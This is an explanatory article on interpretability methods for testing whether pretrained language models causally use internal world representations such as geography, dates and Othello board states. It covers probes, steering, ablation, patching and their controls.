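# Do pretrained language models use their internal representations of the world? The causal evidence

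## World representations in language models and the tools that test them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the model solely to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After this stage the model is *pretrained*, and most companies train it further before they release it as a chat assistant. Although a pretrained model has learned only from text, researchers can apply a simple formula to the numbers it computes when it reaches a city's name and recover roughly where on Earth the city lies. Similar formulas recover dates, the locations of objects in a story, and whether a statement is true. These results don't establish that the model uses this information when it answers. The direct way to find out is to change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

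### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the noun several words earlier. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

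$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) This running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the stream at any layer equals the starting vectors plus everything earlier components have added, so researchers can trace a quantity back to its origin or add one of their own. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

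A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular text, while its *weights* are the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every text.

A *world representation* is a pattern in a model's activations that varies with a fact about the world or about the situation in the text. An example would be a component that grows the further east a city lies. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a stricter definition of a "world model", which requires a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps the network's internal state to a simplified description of the world. The function must be simple because an arbitrarily complicated one could compute the description itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The definition also requires that no equally simple function can do the same from the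 raw input. This second condition is demanding, because a linear function can recover rough geography from mere counts of which words occur near each other.

Language models store some facts about the world in their weights, such as the longitude of Paris, which they learn in training. Other facts come only from the prompt, as when a story puts a key in box 2. Researchers who edit a model's representations need different precautions for each kind. Changing the longitude represented at the word "Paris" may leave other stored knowledge about Paris untouched. An edit that moves the key has to account for the original sentence, which later layers can still use.

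### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2, a family of openly available models from Meta, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a ridge regression:

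$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per place and one column per activation dimension. These models have between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions. $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large probe weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the second term, a probe with thousands of adjustable weights could memorise its examples. For a new place with activation row vector $h$, the prediction is $h\hat W$.

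The usual score is $R^2$ on held-out data, meaning places that played no part in the fit:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average for every place scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. At 0.9, the probe's squared errors add up to a tenth of those from guessing the average. For probes that sort things into categories, researchers often add a control task, in which they assign the labels at random and retrain the probe. If accuracy on the random labels comes close to accuracy on the real ones, the probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise.

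Passing such tests shows only that a quantity is *decodable*. Gurnee and Tegmark say this of their own probes, and Barez and colleagues explain why. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with the target, or later layers may never use the direction it found.

### Steering, ablation, patching and interchange

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations in order to push a quantity up or down:

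$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ can be a probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs, such as true and false statements. An early example of a related method involved a 2017 network that predicted Amazon reviews letter by letter. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at one produced positive continuations, and fixing it at zero produced negative ones.

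*Ablation* takes something away. For a single direction $w$, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Researchers also ablate single neurons or whole components by setting their activity to zero or to its average. Information is rarely confined to one direction, so the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. If the model then gets worse at its task, a control tests whether removing the same amount of random information would have hurt as much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) includes this control and then a second check, in which explicitly restoring the removed information should bring performance close to its old level. A null result is hard to interpret because the model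 may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the answer another way.

*Activation patching* borrows the new value from another run. The researcher processes a source text and a target text, then processes the target again with one activation replaced:

$$h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{target}}) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{source}})$$

The subscripts give the layer and the token position. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the patched run's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the transplanted activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. But patching copies the whole vector, including any other information it held about the Eiffel Tower.

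An *interchange intervention* is more selective, and it starts from a hypothesis about the computation. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two. Take 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source. Swapping only the intermediate sum should give 9 + 3 = 12, which is the answer to neither problem. For a variable that occupies some subspace of the activations, the swap is

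$$\tilde h_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. For a single direction $w$, written as a column, $P = ww^\top / \|w\|^2$. *PLOT* (2026) gives the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy: the fraction of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap agrees with what the hypothesis predicts.

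*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" as another name for patching in general. The narrower sense is worth keeping, because a specific prediction like 12 is much harder to match by luck than a shift from one prompt's answer to the other's. But the test can still be abused. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complicated mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary causal hypothesis, so the demand for simple functions applies here too.

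### An example in two dimensions

A hypothetical model has a residual stream with only two numbers per token. An activation's dot product with the probe direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, gives a city's longitude in units of ten degrees east. The perpendicular direction, $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, tracks the city's size. City A has the activation $(2, 1)$ and city B has $(4.6, 2.8)$. The prompt asks whether a landmark at 30° east is east or west of city A, and the later layers answer "east" whenever the dot product with $w$ is below 3.

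Reading city A gives $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, or 20° east. Removing the direction means subtracting $2w$, and pushing the city 30° east means adding $3w$. The swap replaces city A's reading of 2 with city B's reading, which is $0.6 \times 4.6 + 0.8 \times 2.8 = 5$.

| Operation on city A | Activation | Reading along $w$ (longitude) | Reading along $u$ (size) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
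| None | (2.0, 1.0) | 2 | 1 | east |
| Remove $w$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | east |
| Push by $3w$ | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 | west |
| Swap in B's longitude | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 | west |
| Patch in all of B | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 | 2 | west |
| Push by $3u$ (control) | (4.4, −0.8) | 2 | 4 | east |

Removing the longitude doesn't change the answer, although this model relies on it by construction. The ablation sets the longitude to zero, which moves the city to the Greenwich meridian, and that is also west of the landmark. The push and the swap produce the same vector, but the experimenter picks the 5 in the push, while the swap takes it from a real city, which guards against values that would never occur in the model. The full patch changes the answer too, but it also copies city B's size, so an experimenter who did not know the rule could not tell whether the longitude or the size was responsible. The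 last row is a *control direction*, a push of the same strength along something irrelevant, and it leaves the answer unchanged, as it should.

If the later layers instead compute the answer from $u$ alone, the probe predicts the longitude exactly as well as before, but no edit along $w$ changes the answer.

### The Othello result

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) set the standard for such tests with an experiment on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the mover's own, which is then flipped. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million random legal games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training,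 its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization alone cannot explain this, because a version whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02 percent of the time.

A nonlinear probe predicted the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's prediction changed for one chosen square. After an edit to one layer, the next layer tended to partly restore the square's original state, so they edited several layers in turn.

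They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edited predictions closely matched the legal moves on the new board, whereas an edit that merely damaged the network would have made the predictions haphazardly worse.

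Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent in this first study because their labels marked each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With labels to match, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Steering was also enough to edit the board representation. Adding one direction to the residual stream at each layer flipped a disc and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding another erased a disc and cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong quantity.

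From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has shortcuts for finding moves without the complete board. Edits to the board representation still work in that phase (errors fall from 1.99 to 0.11), so the network seems to use both methods in parallel.

### What pretrained models lack by comparison

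Othello has three advantages over ordinary text for these experiments. First, its rules determine what should follow from any edit, even one that produces a board that could not occur in a real game, whereas no simulator computes what should follow if Paris were at Moscow's longitude. Second, 64 squares with three possible values each describe the state of the game almost completely. There is no comparable list of a model's information about Paris, and an edit to the city's longitude leaves its country, language and river unchanged. Third, Othello-GPT chooses among 60 outputs, each of which is legal or illegal under the rules, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of which may be acceptable continuations of a sentence.

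In their 2025 definition, Li and colleagues think it unlikely, given the complexity of the world, that anyone will find a representation inside ChatGPT that completely determines its output. They speculate that general-purpose systems contain at most *local* world models, which operate for some kinds of input and not for others. As a compromise, the Othello researchers had already proposed in 2022 to generate sentences from an artificial world whose state and rules the experimenter knows. This restores much of the experimenter's control, but it tests the model on a far smaller world than the one its training text describes.

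## What it means for a model to use a representation

Researchers often write that a model "uses" or "encodes" a quantity, which can mean at least four things. The quantity may be *decodable*, meaning a probe can predict it. Disturbing it may *damage* the output. Editing it may produce a *directed change*, where the output changes to match the edited value while unrelated properties stay the same. Or it may be a *shared variable* that several tasks depend on, so one edit changes all their answers consistently.

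An invented song can carry all four. Suppose that a model correctly dates the song to 1975, and that a linear probe with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ reads this year as $w^\top h + b$ from the residual stream at the last token of the title. To move the year to 1995, researchers replace $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{20}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which raises the probe's reading by exactly 20. They then ask for the year, the decade and whether the song predates 1990. Each question needs its own run, because a model that has just written "1995" could work out the decade from its own text.

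| Situation | Year | Decade | Before 1990? | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1975 | 1970s | yes | correct |
| Edit; year only decodable | 1975 | 1970s | yes | correct |
| Edit; damage only | 1968 | 1980s | no | often wrong |
| Edit; directed change in one task | 1995 | 1970s | yes | correct |
| Edit; shared variable | 1995 | 1990s | no | correct |

The yes-or-no question is the weakest of the three, since a damaged model may answer "no" by luck. It helps to also ask whether the song came out before 2000, because that answer should stay "yes".

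### Decodable information that a network does not need

A probe that succeeds on unseen songs, and fails when researchers shuffle the years, supports the claim that the year is decodable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave an early warning against concluding more from such a result. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 82.9 percent when the network's training sentences had mixed tenses.

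Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but it was again almost the same whether or not tense varied in training. In an artificial version of the task, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings as noise, and a probe detected it well above chance.

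These were small networks trained for a single task, but the same gap appears in transformers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that learned sequences of correctly nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth and distance from the activations, but ablating the directions the probes found barely changed the models' behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether a pretrained language model uses a representation, because the model learns to predict all kinds of text and almost any fact helps predict some of it. The model might use the song's year when it continues a music review but not when it answers a direct question. The probe might also be picking up the artist's era, which predicts the year fairly well.

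### Damage without a direction

If ablating the year direction makes the model misdate songs, the output depends on something along that direction. The random-removal control from the amnesic probing studies can overturn such a result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the original removal method did less harm than random removal in two of three cases. Two methods that were more precise did not have this problem. Researchers should also check that the model can still name the artist and write fluent sentences, because misdating is weak evidence about the year direction if the model has lost these abilities too.

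An ablation can cause damage that passes these checks even when pushing along the same direction doesn't change the answer as intended. The year direction may overlap with activity that identifies the song, so removing it also removes information about which song the question concerns. The answer then becomes 1968 or 1983, and no push along the direction yields 1995. The reverse can also happen. If the model holds a second copy of the year, ablating the first may cause no visible damage, while a strong push on the first still overrides the second.

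### Directed change and its controls

Steering and interchange interventions can show that behaviour changes in a predicted direction, because the researcher specifies the expected answer in advance. The most common control is a random direction of equal size, which is needed because a random push can also shift behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction at the highest strength lowered the rate of "social" events in generated stories by 7.8 percentage points. Steering towards social events gave a rate 33.9 points above this control, and steering away gave a rate 24.9 points below it. Measured against unsteered stories, the effects would have been about 26 and 33 points respectively, making steering away look stronger.

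Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random edit of the same length as the 20-year edit typically changes the probe's reading by only about a third of a year ($20/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.31$). This control shows what a disturbance of that size does, but it can't rule out that the 20-year edit's effect comes from a related direction, such as one for modern-sounding music.

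*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore uses stricter controls to test a direction that makes Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, less likely to agree with a user's false statements. All directions were matched by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The steering direction had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale, while 95 percent of random directions stayed below 2.35. That threshold rose to 4.12 for directions built from the same example pairs, but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random. Four of these 320 directions had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the test that Luo and colleagues had fixed beforehand. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so this control partly compared the direction with itself.

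A control direction can also have its own meaning. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires the target direction to raise the probability of the target relative to an alternative, the alternative's direction to lower it, and random directions to do neither. For the song, an edit towards 1955 should make the model answer 1955.

The claim also requires that the edit leave other properties unchanged. In the song example, an edit that yields 1995 by swapping in a different song would also change the artist. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. On Llama-2 7B, the best results came from a method trained to change the target attribute and preserve the others simultaneously.

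Researchers need to check separately whether steering harms a model's fluency. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four chat models on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answers by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control direction had almost no effect. But even settings chosen to lower scores on three benchmarks by at most three percentage points made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity, the usual measure of this, by 6.6 percent. They also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about 10 points.

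### One state, several questions

An edit can change one answer as intended without changing anything that other computations use. It might only make the token "1995" more likely, so that the model still answers "the 1970s" when asked for the decade. The model might also keep separate representations for separate questions. To support the claim that different questions draw on a shared variable, researchers have to make the same edit before the model reaches the question, and then vary the question.

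Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using two small puzzles with known rules. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they edited the internal representation of one written state and left the text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited state, it should apply the next move to that state, and it did so in 80 percent of cases in one puzzle and 91 percent in the other. With random edits of the same rank, it did so in about 2 percent of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely supplied an answer.

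They also examined a popular form of steering that adds an average activation from worked examples of a task. In a Llama model, it produced 82 percent of the reference effect on translation into Spanish. However, the added vector was 26 times as long as the natural difference between activations with correct examples and with scrambled ones, and it had almost no effect when scaled down to the length of that difference. For turning present-tense verbs into the past in a Qwen model, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference. So steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state the model would have formed itself at the edited layer.

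In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one internal code can serve many operations, such as comparing, inverting or updating what a prompt has described. They recorded the model's state before the operation appeared, then compared a single shared code with separate codes for each operation. In both models they studied in detail, the shared code gave a shorter description of the later responses with nearly equal accuracy. As a check, they ran the method on 16 small transformers whose internal routes they had built themselves. It identified 14 correctly, but labelled one of the 12 without a purely shared route as shared. The tasks used relations, programs and proofs set out in prompts, so the result may not apply to facts the model has stored, such as the year a song was released.

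### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many claims about models' internals are stronger than the evidence for them. They sort evidence using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each rung represents a harder kind of question than the one below, and evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

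Observations can show whether the activation $h$ and the output $y$ are statistically dependent, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Probing is observational, so it supports only the claim that the year can be decoded from the activation. The activation and the output could be dependent because some other feature influences both.

Interventions such as ablation, patching and steering compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where *do* means that the researcher sets the activation and lets the rest of the model run. They support claims about the average effect of that edit on the tested prompts. A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary or is *the* mechanism, since other components might have done the same. Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a control handle. They ask for further evidence before calling it a variable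 in the model's computation, namely that it works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else and combines properly with later steps.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular run, such as what the output $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ would have been for the prompt $x_0$ that produced "1975" if $h$ had been replaced with $\tilde h$. According to Joshi and colleagues, answering this requires a model of which background factors produced that run and which of them stay fixed, and ordinary patching doesn't provide one.

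This requirement seems too strict for the activations themselves. A network with fixed weights and a fixed random seed is deterministic, so researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see exactly what the network would have produced. The requirement is more reasonable for concepts. To say what the model would have answered if it had taken a song to be from 1995, researchers have to assume that their edit changed the year and nothing else, which no single rerun can establish.

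Ablation and steering are on the same rung of the causal ladder, so the ladder alone does not distinguish damage from directed change. It is more useful for checking how claims are worded. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47 percent if they excused conventional phrases. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately. The study also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information.

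### A readable state that did not control decisions

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested language models on a distinction from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, and less after one they have realised by closing the account. The models read short scenarios with paper or realised outcomes and gave a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Across 25 models, the answers depended on the scenario but did not follow the human pattern, and larger realised losses raised the wagers.

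The internal tests used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The average difference between realised and paper scenarios in the residual stream at layer 18, computed from 756 matched pairs of prompts, gave a direction for telling them apart. The realised version scored higher along this direction than its paper partner in 91.1 percent of 756 validation pairs. The figure was 80.6 percent for the 324 pairs that called for wagers or investment choices, and 92.9 percent for 28 pairs written by another model. The distinction was therefore decodable by the usual standard.

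The direction did not predict the decisions, however. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were almost uncorrelated with differences in wager (0.072) or risk preference (0.001). Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the final token while Gemma answered 648 prompts, with strengths from −50 to +150. Positive strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but the negative strength also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength, and average risk preferences changed by less than 0.1.

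The researchers favour the explanation that the direction tracks the meaning of the scenario but does not connect to the process that picks the numbers. Instruction-following habits, default answers and numbers in the prompt may dominate that process. They also allow that the direction may capture a broad contrast between open and closed situations. They reject the idea that the push was too weak, because a negative push should then at least have reversed the effect. This argument is unconvincing, since a push too weak to have an effect would not reverse one either.

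Their diagnostic check also suggests that steering may not have changed the state at all. When they asked Gemma to label each scenario as realised or paper, steering at +100 raised the share of "realised" labels only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent. (The check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts repeated the instruction.) If steering did not change the state, the wagers are weak evidence about whether decisions depend on it. Steering also disturbed the answer format, so only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable comparisons at each strength. The null result applies only to the one layer and token position tested.

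Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, obtained the opposite result for the language in which a model writes. He found the direction that best separated English from Chinese sentences in Qwen 3.5-2B. When he added it at layer 18 while the model responded to English prompts, 99.4 percent of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random directions of the same length. With Chinese prompts, steering towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 percent to 0.1 percent, while random directions left it at 86.6 percent.

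Srivastav also measured repetition and found that the last layer was a poor place to steer, because the output switched language but often fell into loops. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random directions in late layers also caused some language drift, so the evidence that the effect is specific to the language direction is weaker for that model. Steering towards English worked in Qwen's middle layers, but removing the direction there or in the early layers left Chinese output at its normal level. Only removing it at the last layer cut the Chinese share sharply, to 17.6 percent.

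The random controls make the language result much stronger than a before-and-after comparison would. They would have added little to the wager experiment, where there was no effect to attribute. That experiment needed an edit known to change the wagers, to show that the set-up could detect a change. Choice of language also affects the output more directly. It shows in almost every token the model writes, whereas the difference between a paper loss and a realised one can affect a wager only through a further decision about risk.

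## Where real places are

The location of a real place is one of the easiest facts to read from a language model's activations, and researchers have read it from more than two dozen models. Far fewer experiments have changed the location encoded in the activations and checked the model's answer. Most of those tested small models or produced effects that are hard to interpret.

### Maps in the activations

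Gurnee and Tegmark collected place names at three scales. The world set has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures, each with a Wikipedia article that had at least 5,000 views in three years. The second set has 29,997 places in the United States, including counties, postcodes and colleges. The third has 19,838 places in New York City, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The table gives the $R^2$ of their probes on held-out places, measured 60 percent of the way through each Llama-2 model.

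| Places | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The probes predict locations more accurately from larger models. Scores for New York are low because most of the places are obscure, but the largest model's advantage over the smaller ones is also greatest there. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, is only slightly better than the linear probe and sometimes worse, so the linear probe captures nearly all the location information that either can find.

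The probes worked about equally well whether or not the prompt included a request for the place's coordinates, so the model computes a location when it processes the name, even without such a request. Putting ten random tokens before the name did lower the probes' accuracy.

Other models contain similar maps. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its probes predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and scored near zero when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. These scores are lower than Gurnee and Tegmark's, but the probes had only 45 cities to learn from. This part of the study involved no intervention, so it is evidence only that the coordinates can be decoded.

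### Could the probe build the map from country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection to their own result. Suppose that the model represents only which country a place is in. Each country $c$ has its own direction $u_c$ of length 1, all these directions are perpendicular, and the activation at a place's name is $u_c$ plus unrelated information. The researchers give the probe the true latitudes during training, so the regression can choose

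$$w = \sum_c \bar y_c \, u_c$$

where $\bar y_c$ is the average latitude of the places in country $c$. The probe's reading $w^\top h$ is then $\bar y_c$ for every place in that country. It draws a map with each country in the right position, but the geometry comes from the training labels. The model would have no representation of which countries are near each other.

Such a probe can still have a high $R^2$, because its only errors are the differences in latitude within each country, and most countries are small compared with the Earth. Mainland Portugal, for instance, spans about five degrees of latitude. The objection also applies to the map of the United States if the model represents which state a place is in.

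To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country out of the probe's training data and then predicted the locations of its places. If the country directions are unrelated, the probe never learns a weight for the missing one and should put that country's places near the middle of the map. They scored the prediction for each place by its *proximity error*, the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions score 0.5 on average.

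For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without any places from the country. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. The errors for countries and states are well below 0.5, but that is a lenient standard, because a probe that put every left-out country in the middle of the map could often beat it. The middle is usually closer to a given target than a randomly chosen place is.

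The positions of the predictions are more informative, because countries left out of the probe's training tended to appear in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The result counts against the simple version of the objection, in which country directions have nothing in common, but it doesn't exclude overlapping labels. If France shares a "Western Europe" feature with Belgium and Spain, a probe trained on those two would put France in roughly the right direction even if the model had no finer map. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their result.

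They also tested whether the model represents the latitudes of cities and lakes along separate directions. Leaving out a whole type of place when training the probe raised the 70B model's world error only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe's directions mostly carry over from one type to another.

### A map with more than two dimensions

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for more of the structure behind these probes. An ordinary probe tries to predict latitude and longitude because the researcher has chosen them. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns what to predict. It searches for a function $f$ of a place's coordinates $z$ that a linear probe can read from the activations as accurately as possible:

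$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|_2^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply across the map. The function must also average zero and have a fixed variance, because otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless solution. After finding one function the method looks for the next, which must be uncorrelated with those before it. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ in which activations move as each function $f_k$ changes. Together they give every location a point in activation space:

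$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

As $z$ moves across the map, these points trace out a curved sheet, which is an example of a *manifold*.

Modell fitted the probe to layer 16 of Llama-2 7B using half of 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and tested it on the other half. The best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and three functions were considerably easier to predict than all the others. When Modell rotated the first 32 functions to make each as concentrated as possible, many corresponded to individual states.

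This richer geometry doesn't settle the objection about labels. A linear probe could pick out Texas if the model had a separate label for each state, or if it placed locations on a smooth sheet that bends through enough dimensions for a flat boundary to separate Texas from everywhere else. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested an intermediate possibility, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a combination of the nearest ones.

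The curvature matters for causal tests. Moving an activation in a straight line along the latitude direction can take it off the sheet, to a point that no real place produces, and the model may then respond badly even if it routinely uses location. Modell's method avoids part of this problem because it supplies a steering vector $\hat\phi(z)$ for any chosen location. However, Modell ran the steering experiment only on the release dates of songs, films and books, with some success, so the spatial map has not been tested this way.

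### Removing single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark did include a small causal test of their own. They searched Llama-2 7B for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity tracks the true locations of places. They then set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts in which its loss rose most. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.)

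For one neuron, all ten contexts concern climate. In seven of them, the next token is a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The largest increase in loss was 2.107, which means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its earlier value, assuming the standard natural logarithms. For the other neuron, the missing word was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts, including one that describes Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

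Ablating these neurons did harm the model's predictions in the listed contexts, and the common themes in the lists are hard to explain by chance. But any neuron has ten contexts where ablating it does the most harm, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect of these ablations on ordinary text or compare them with ablations of random neurons. Ablating a single neuron also can't show how much the model depends on the whole map, since many other neurons may carry similar information.

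It is equally unclear whether the neurons encode coordinates. A neuron that responds to the tropics, or to Europe, would correlate with latitude or longitude and produce much the same lists. Gurnee and Tegmark overstate the case when they call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial features. Setting a neuron to zero does not specify a new location, so the experiment could not have shown a change toward a particular place.

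### Moving cities along a probe's gradient

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to move cities to chosen locations inside two language models that are small by current standards. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, predicts the next token. DeBERTa-v2, with 1.5 billion, belongs to a family of models that learn by filling in missing words.

They first gave the models prompts asking for the latitude and longitude of cities in 100 countries, including each city's district to distinguish, for example, London in Ontario from London in England. They then trained probes on the activations averaged over each prompt's tokens. Some probes minimised the squared error in degrees, which treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart although they are the same meridian. Others minimised the distance over the Earth's surface. Unlike in Gurnee and Tegmark's results, nonlinear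 probes were clearly more accurate than linear ones.

The edit uses a trained probe $g$ in reverse. Training adjusts the probe so that its prediction fits the city. The edit keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activation so that the prediction moves towards a chosen location $y$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(g(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predicted location is from $y$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Chen and colleagues used the city's true location as $y$ in most of their tests. Replacing the minus sign with a plus moves the prediction away from $y$.

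In the first task, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited the activations in an earlier layer, ran the remaining layers, and tested the classifier again. Edits towards the city's true location raised the classifier's accuracy, and the gain grew steadily with the size of the edit. Edits away from the true location lowered accuracy, and random noise made no difference. The classifier's score for the right country rose by 0.122 on average. When the classifier used DeBERTa, edits based on distance over the Earth's surface raised accuracy by 0.025 more than edits based on squared error.

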